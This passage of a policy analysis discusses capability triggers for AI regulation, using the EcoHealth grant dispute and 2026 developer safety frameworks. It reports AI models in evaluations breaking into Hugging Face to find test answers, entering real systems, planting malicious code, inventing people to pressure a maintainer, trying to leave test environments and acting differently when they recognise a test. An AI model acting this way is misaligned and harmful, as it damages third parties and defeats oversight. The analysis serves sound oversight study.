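The condition specified neither a measurement nor a time, so both sides could defend their reading. EcoHealth's argument is weakened by its own fifth-year report, which, according to the passage HHS quotes, described "an increasing viral titer". EcoHealth later said nobody had measured viral titer. NIH's reading also better fits the condition's purpose, which was to let officials look at a worrying result before anyone was sure what it meant.

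### When did EcoHealth have to report it?

EcoHealth also argued that it had already reported the result. It said that it had described the same experiment in its fourth-year report in April 2018, and that NIH had raised no objection when the two sides discussed that report in July. NIH's experts compared the two descriptions and thought it more likely than not that they concerned different experiments.

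If EcoHealth was right, the experiment probably took place during the year NIH accidentally left out the condition. HHS maintains that the condition applied throughout, and EcoHealth did have the institute's July 2016 letter. EcoHealth also protested that its award notice did not contain the words "immediately notify". That is true of the 2016 wording, but the June 2018 notice included an instruction to notify officials "immediately".

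The original laboratory notebooks could have settled whether there were one or two experiments, but they were in Wuhan. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth forwarded the requests to the Wuhan institute and received nothing. It pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop funding the institute 18 months before asking for the notebooks, and that political tension had cut off communication. But EcoHealth's contract with the institute also lacked the guarantee of access to records that federal rules required.

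HHS OIG did not try to decide who was right about the science. The auditors agreed with NIH that putting a result in an annual report is not immediate notification, but found that NIH had never explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should give notice. NIH also took almost two years to follow up on a late report, though department policy required it to do so within 30 days.

The auditors recommended that NIH define "immediate notification", and NIH promised to act within 90 days. The Oversight.gov page for the HHS OIG audit still listed the recommendation as open in 2026. NIH's general biosafety guidelines do set a deadline, requiring institutions to report significant accidents and violations within thirty days, according to NIH (2026). Those guidelines also require immediate notice of some exposures to pathogens.

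### The debarment

HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and debarred it in January 2025. The debarment excludes EcoHealth from federal grants and contracts until May 2029. HHS also debarred EcoHealth's former president, Peter Daszak, as the House Oversight Committee announced. In 2023, HHS had debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years after it failed to contest the proposed debarment.

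The HHS memorandum lists EcoHealth's failure to immediately report growth above the limit among its reasons, but it does not address EcoHealth's argument about genetic copies. Most of its other reasons concern EcoHealth's conduct afterwards, including the late report and the failure to press for the notebooks. EcoHealth claimed that NIH's computer system locked it out when it tried to submit the report. NIH's logs showed no lockout, and EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days over the two years.

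HHS debarred EcoHealth under a broad standard that covers any cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects an organisation's present responsibility. HHS could therefore debar it without settling which measurement counted. The numerical limit still mattered, because it gave NIH a particular result to ask about. But the case is weak evidence that officials could have enforced the limit on its own.

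A Democratic staff report from the House investigation, summarised in the memorandum, concluded that the results in both annual reports arguably exceeded the limit. If so, NIH had the first report in 2018 and did not notice, which shows that a numerical trigger is of little use if nobody compares the results with it.

### How officials applied the forecast

Only a handful of projects reached the HHS panel under the 2017 framework. Few projects may have met the standard, or NIH may have read it narrowly, and the number of referrals isn't enough to tell which. The panel saw only what NIH sent it, so it could not review NIH's decisions not to refer the others.

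NIH referred none of the three EcoHealth awards that the auditors examined. In 2020, staff reviewing the second award noticed a reference to possible enhanced pathogens and asked EcoHealth about it. A week later, they decided that the project did not meet the standard, but noted that this might change. They added another condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work if certain results appeared. For the third award, NIH told the auditors that it had considered the matter but supplied no record of considering a referral.

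Staff had instructions to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a project to an internal committee, the step before the HHS panel. The auditors did not judge whether the decisions were scientifically correct, but recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the instruction. The stop condition may have made it easier to keep a doubtful project away from the panel, since officials could expect to hear about any surprise, but that expectation is reasonable only if the reporting works. HHS OIG also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that unclear policy might let risky research proceed without proper oversight.

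### The 2025 order and the policy of 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 replaced this cautious use of the standard with a much broader approach. It led NIH and other agencies to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the dispute.

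Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. They also objected to the suspension of antibody studies that had no direct connection with a pathogen. The tuberculosis dispute partly reflects two readings of "dangerous". An official who asks whether an experiment could make a germ worse may include tuberculosis, while a scientist who asks whether the result could cause a pandemic may leave it out. Suspending the antibody studies is harder to defend on either reading.

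The White House approved the new policy on July 20, 2026. It replaces a 2024 policy that had succeeded the framework. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the new policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bans federal funding for such research but does not make the research a crime.

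The policy bars funding for seven kinds of work on any pathogen, including research that could make it more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a shift from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of the research. The new approach can cover a dangerous organism that nobody has listed, but it is harder to apply than a list because it requires everyone to predict what an experiment might lead to.

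Researchers and universities must now identify any work that could produce a seriously harmful agent and weigh its risks and benefits before they apply for funding. An independent committee will assess projects that may fall under the ban, replacing the funding agencies' own review. Having one body decide for every agency should make decisions more consistent, but not necessarily predictable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to deter all research on infectious disease.

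A researcher who guesses wrong could lose federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. The agencies had 120 days to publish detailed guidance, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. The 40 suspended projects were to remain suspended in the meantime.

### Writing a stop rule for AI

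A tenfold limit looks much firmer than the British bill's test of whether an expert would call an improvement "meaningful". But it settles only how much growth is too much, and the EcoHealth dispute was mostly about what to measure, when to measure it and whom to tell. An AI law that required developers to stop if a model's hacking ability doubled would cause the same arguments, especially since the choice of score can create or remove a jump. A better condition would specify the test and the deadline:

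> If a model scores above 30% on any run of Test T, version 3, under the attached protocol, the developer must stop further training of that model within 24 hours. The developer must send the score and the complete test logs to the agency within 72 hours of the run, even if it disputes the result.

The last clause would have prevented much of the trouble over EcoHealth's report, because it stops a developer from using its own interpretation as a reason to stay silent. The deadline runs from the test rather than from when managers learn of it. EcoHealth said it passed on its results soon after the laboratory in China sent them, which would mean the laboratory controlled the timing. AI developers also hire outside testers, so they would need contracts that guarantee prompt results and access to the original logs.

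The condition uses a fixed score because AI often lacks a natural baseline like the parent strain of an altered virus. A model trained from scratch has no single parent.

A legislature could not simply copy the rest of the arrangement into a criminal law. NIH could negotiate a condition for one project, revise it each year and withhold money without proving a crime. The Constitution also allows vaguer terms in funding decisions. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld vague criteria for arts grants because vagueness matters less when the government acts as a patron than when it regulates. A prosecutor seeking to imprison EcoHealth's managers over the meaning of "growth" would have faced a much harder case.

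Even a funder has to follow its own rules when it ends a grant. In April 2020, NIH terminated the coronavirus grant "for convenience", which was not a valid ground, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. NIH had to reinstate the grant in July, but it suspended the work in the same letter.

The US government could put a similar stop condition in its contracts with AI companies or in agreements to use its supercomputers. But such conditions bind only developers that want those contracts or that computing access, and the largest AI developers raise most of their money privately. Oversight of pathogen research has the same gap. The administration wants to control privately funded research too, but it needs Congress to pass a law.

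## Developers' own capability thresholds and the 2026 test incidents

The largest AI developers publish their own safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do when a model acquires one. These frameworks are something like a stop condition, and they are the nearest thing to a capability trigger in regular use. California, New York and the EU now require large developers to publish such documents, but the companies still choose most of the content.

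### Writing and testing a threshold

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In both, the company promises to add stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using such weapons.

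OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the "critical" level for hacking. The model must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

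Neither threshold depends on what the developer foresaw, but the people who apply them must decide what "significantly" and "many" mean. Testers can measure hacking ability directly by having a model attack real software in a closed environment. They cannot test weapons capability this way, since that would mean building a weapon, so they use proxy tasks that resemble parts of the work and ask outside experts to probe the model.

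Anthropic at first relied on tests chosen in advance, but in October 2024 it began requiring an affirmative case that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Within about a year, the company had moved from something close to a rule to a standard. Under the February 2026 version of the policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision.

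Numerical thresholds can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant AI progress. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but it used a different baseline, so its estimate does not establish whether the company has reached the threshold.

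### Two decisions made in doubt

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that reach the CBRN threshold. In May 2025 the company applied these protections to its new model Claude Opus 4 without having found that the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and noted that models take longer to assess as they approach it.

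The consequences were fairly mild. Anthropic added software that screens conversations for help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. It put Opus 4 on sale the same month. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3, and had not done so publicly. The objection is fair, but it mainly concerns safeguards. Anthropic had added a higher weapons threshold in March 2025, so it could compare Opus 4 with that threshold, though it had not settled which safeguards a model above it would require.

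OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking. In December 2025 it was already planning as though each new model could reach "high", the level below critical. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had improved their score on one hacking exercise from 27% to 76% in three months. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's use of tools.

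On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had a critical ability, after acting on doubt alone for 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI responded with restrictions rather than a ban. It released Astra soon afterwards because it judged that its safeguards were now good enough, but at first gave only selected testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

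These precautions were more burdensome than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. The company also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The threshold was only part of the reason for these delays, since the training pause followed the Hugging Face breach in July.

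### Who bears the doubt

In both decisions, the trigger was that the company could not rule out a capability. A law with the same kind of trigger would put the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a law draws a line at a 50% success rate on difficult hacking tasks, and a model solves 7 out of 20. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. An official could not prove that the model was over the line, and the developer could not prove that it was under, so the model would be banned only if the developer had the burden of proof.

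If the model had solved 70 out of 200 tasks, the plausible range would be about 29% to 42%, and the developer could rule out the ability. A developer with a safe model therefore gains from testing it more, which is an advantage over a ban based on recklessness.

The disadvantage is that the doubt may never go away. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, developers have more powerful models.

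A company can operate under extra safeguards through years of doubt. If doubt led to a ban instead, every leading model would be illegal until somebody invented a better test. Criminal law could hardly use this trigger, because a prosecutor has to prove the facts that make a defendant guilty.

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but admitted that the decision relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. To avoid depending on those judgements alone, it committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It then matters less whether Anthropic can rule out that a model has reached the threshold, because the commitment applies either way.

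### Promises the companies can rewrite

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with narrower commitments. It now promises to delay if it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it does not yet match.

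Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also blamed the ambiguity of its thresholds and a political climate hostile to regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as a move from a "binary trigger" to more flexible responses. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

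The argument about competitors supports a law, since a law would bind all of them, but the argument about ambiguity does not, because a legislature that copied the old thresholds would copy their ambiguity too. The new conditions are also hard to check, because Anthropic needs "clear evidence" about models its rivals keep secret to know whether it has a significant lead. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

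At OpenAI, the dispute is about who applies the thresholds. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. The reported move came before the August statement about Astra, so it was not a response to it. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and said that research leaders for each kind of risk report to its head of safety.

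TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both accounts describe the same division of work among senior staff. This division may put the analysis closer to the engineers, but it also makes it harder to tell who decides that a model has crossed a threshold. A law that relied on the company's decision should at least require the company to name that person.

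### Why the measurements fall short

A developer can rule out an ability too easily if its testers do not bring out the model's best performance. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model try several times and counting its best attempt. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. It would therefore score far below a 50% threshold with one attempt and well above it with ten. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but if a ban depends on whether developers can rule an ability out, every developer has a reason to prefer weak tests.

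Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into attacks, so the test could not measure any ability beyond that level. OpenAI also worried that material from the test had entered the training data, and built a replacement from 20 more recently published flaws. A statute that named the original test would have needed an amendment within months.

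Another problem is that when a model recognises a test, the result doesn't reliably show what the model would do if it thought the consequences were real. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation, according to Zvi's review of the card. Such a model may behave better in a test than in use, but it may also behave worse. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, its models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that some part of the situation was fake.

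Outside assessors are one answer to these weaknesses. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

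An assessor inside the company can check whether the testers tried hard enough and read results that the company would rather not publish. This addresses the problem of evidence better than anything a regulator could do from outside. But the assessors apply the company's thresholds or their own, and two of them could still disagree about what counts as "significantly assist". Their access also depends on contracts with the companies they assess, and they cannot stop a training run by publishing a worrying report.

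### Models that attacked real systems

Several tests in 2026 caused the kind of harm they were meant to predict. The best known led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

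A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that two outside research firms published their own findings alongside OpenAI's in August.

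The breach led Anthropic to search its own records. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In a similar case, Meta blamed an outside testing company's misconfiguration, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

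No such error caused the incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. In late July, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, 2026). AISI saw "a shift in the risk landscape" because the harm arose without anybody misusing the models (MLex, *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026).

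### A new ability, a bad tendency or a configuration error?

Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most serious of its four. Anthropic had asked the model to find information hidden in a fictional company's network. The model instead published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

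The incident is poor evidence of a new ability. Anthropic reported that its models had used basic techniques and exploited no complex flaws, so the break-in does not show that Mythos 5 could defeat the well-defended targets in OpenAI's definition of "critical". The model did work towards its goal for many hours without help, but Anthropic already knew it had that ability.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The model could not have reached a real system without the configuration error. But in AISI's case, which involved the same model, the testers had opened the connection on purpose. This suggests that the error gave the model an opportunity to act as it did but does not fully explain why it did so.

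By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

A bad tendency is therefore the best explanation of why the model used its opportunity. It would still be difficult to turn into a trigger. Anthropic measured how often its models misbehaved in three simulated scenarios:

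| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A ban at 65% would apply only to Mythos 5 in the first scenario, only to Sonnet 4.6 in the second, and to no model in the third. Anthropic warns against using these figures to infer the models' exact ranking, because the figures depend on details of the automated tester.

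### Three legal tests, one incident

Suppose three countries each ban AI systems after an incident like this one, using different triggers.

| Trigger | What officials ask | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Did it show that it can break into well-defended systems unaided? | No ban on this evidence |
| Intent | Did it do something harmful that its developer did not intend? | Ban |
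| Foreseeability | Did it do something harmful that its developer could not reasonably have foreseen? | Depends on how officials describe the behaviour |

Mythos 5 clearly does not meet the capability test, but only because the test specifies well-defended targets. If the test covered any hacking at all, as the trait in S. 5493 might, Mythos 5 would meet it.

The intent test is hard to apply to this incident. Anthropic obviously did not want its model to attack a security company, but it did want the model to attack a computer system, so a defence lawyer could describe the incident as intended behaviour aimed at the wrong target. A test of the model's own intent would be even harder to apply. In July, Anthropic accepted the model's statements that it was in a simulation as evidence of what it believed. Six weeks later, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that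 basis. If the developer can reverse its own conclusion about the same incident, two courts could easily disagree.

Whether the foreseeability test would ban the model depends on how specifically officials describe its behaviour. If they ask only whether reckless behaviour was foreseeable, they would allow the model, because Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both problems, including an earlier model that searched for users' credentials. They would ban it if they ask whether an attack this severe was foreseeable, because Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of anything on that scale.

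A legislature could regulate the tests instead. For example, it could require someone to verify that the test machines cannot reach the internet before anyone runs a model with its safeguards off. An inspector could easily check this. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. The rule would also have prohibited AISI's test, which deliberately used an open internet connection. It would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had given its models no direct internet access and they reached the internet anyway.
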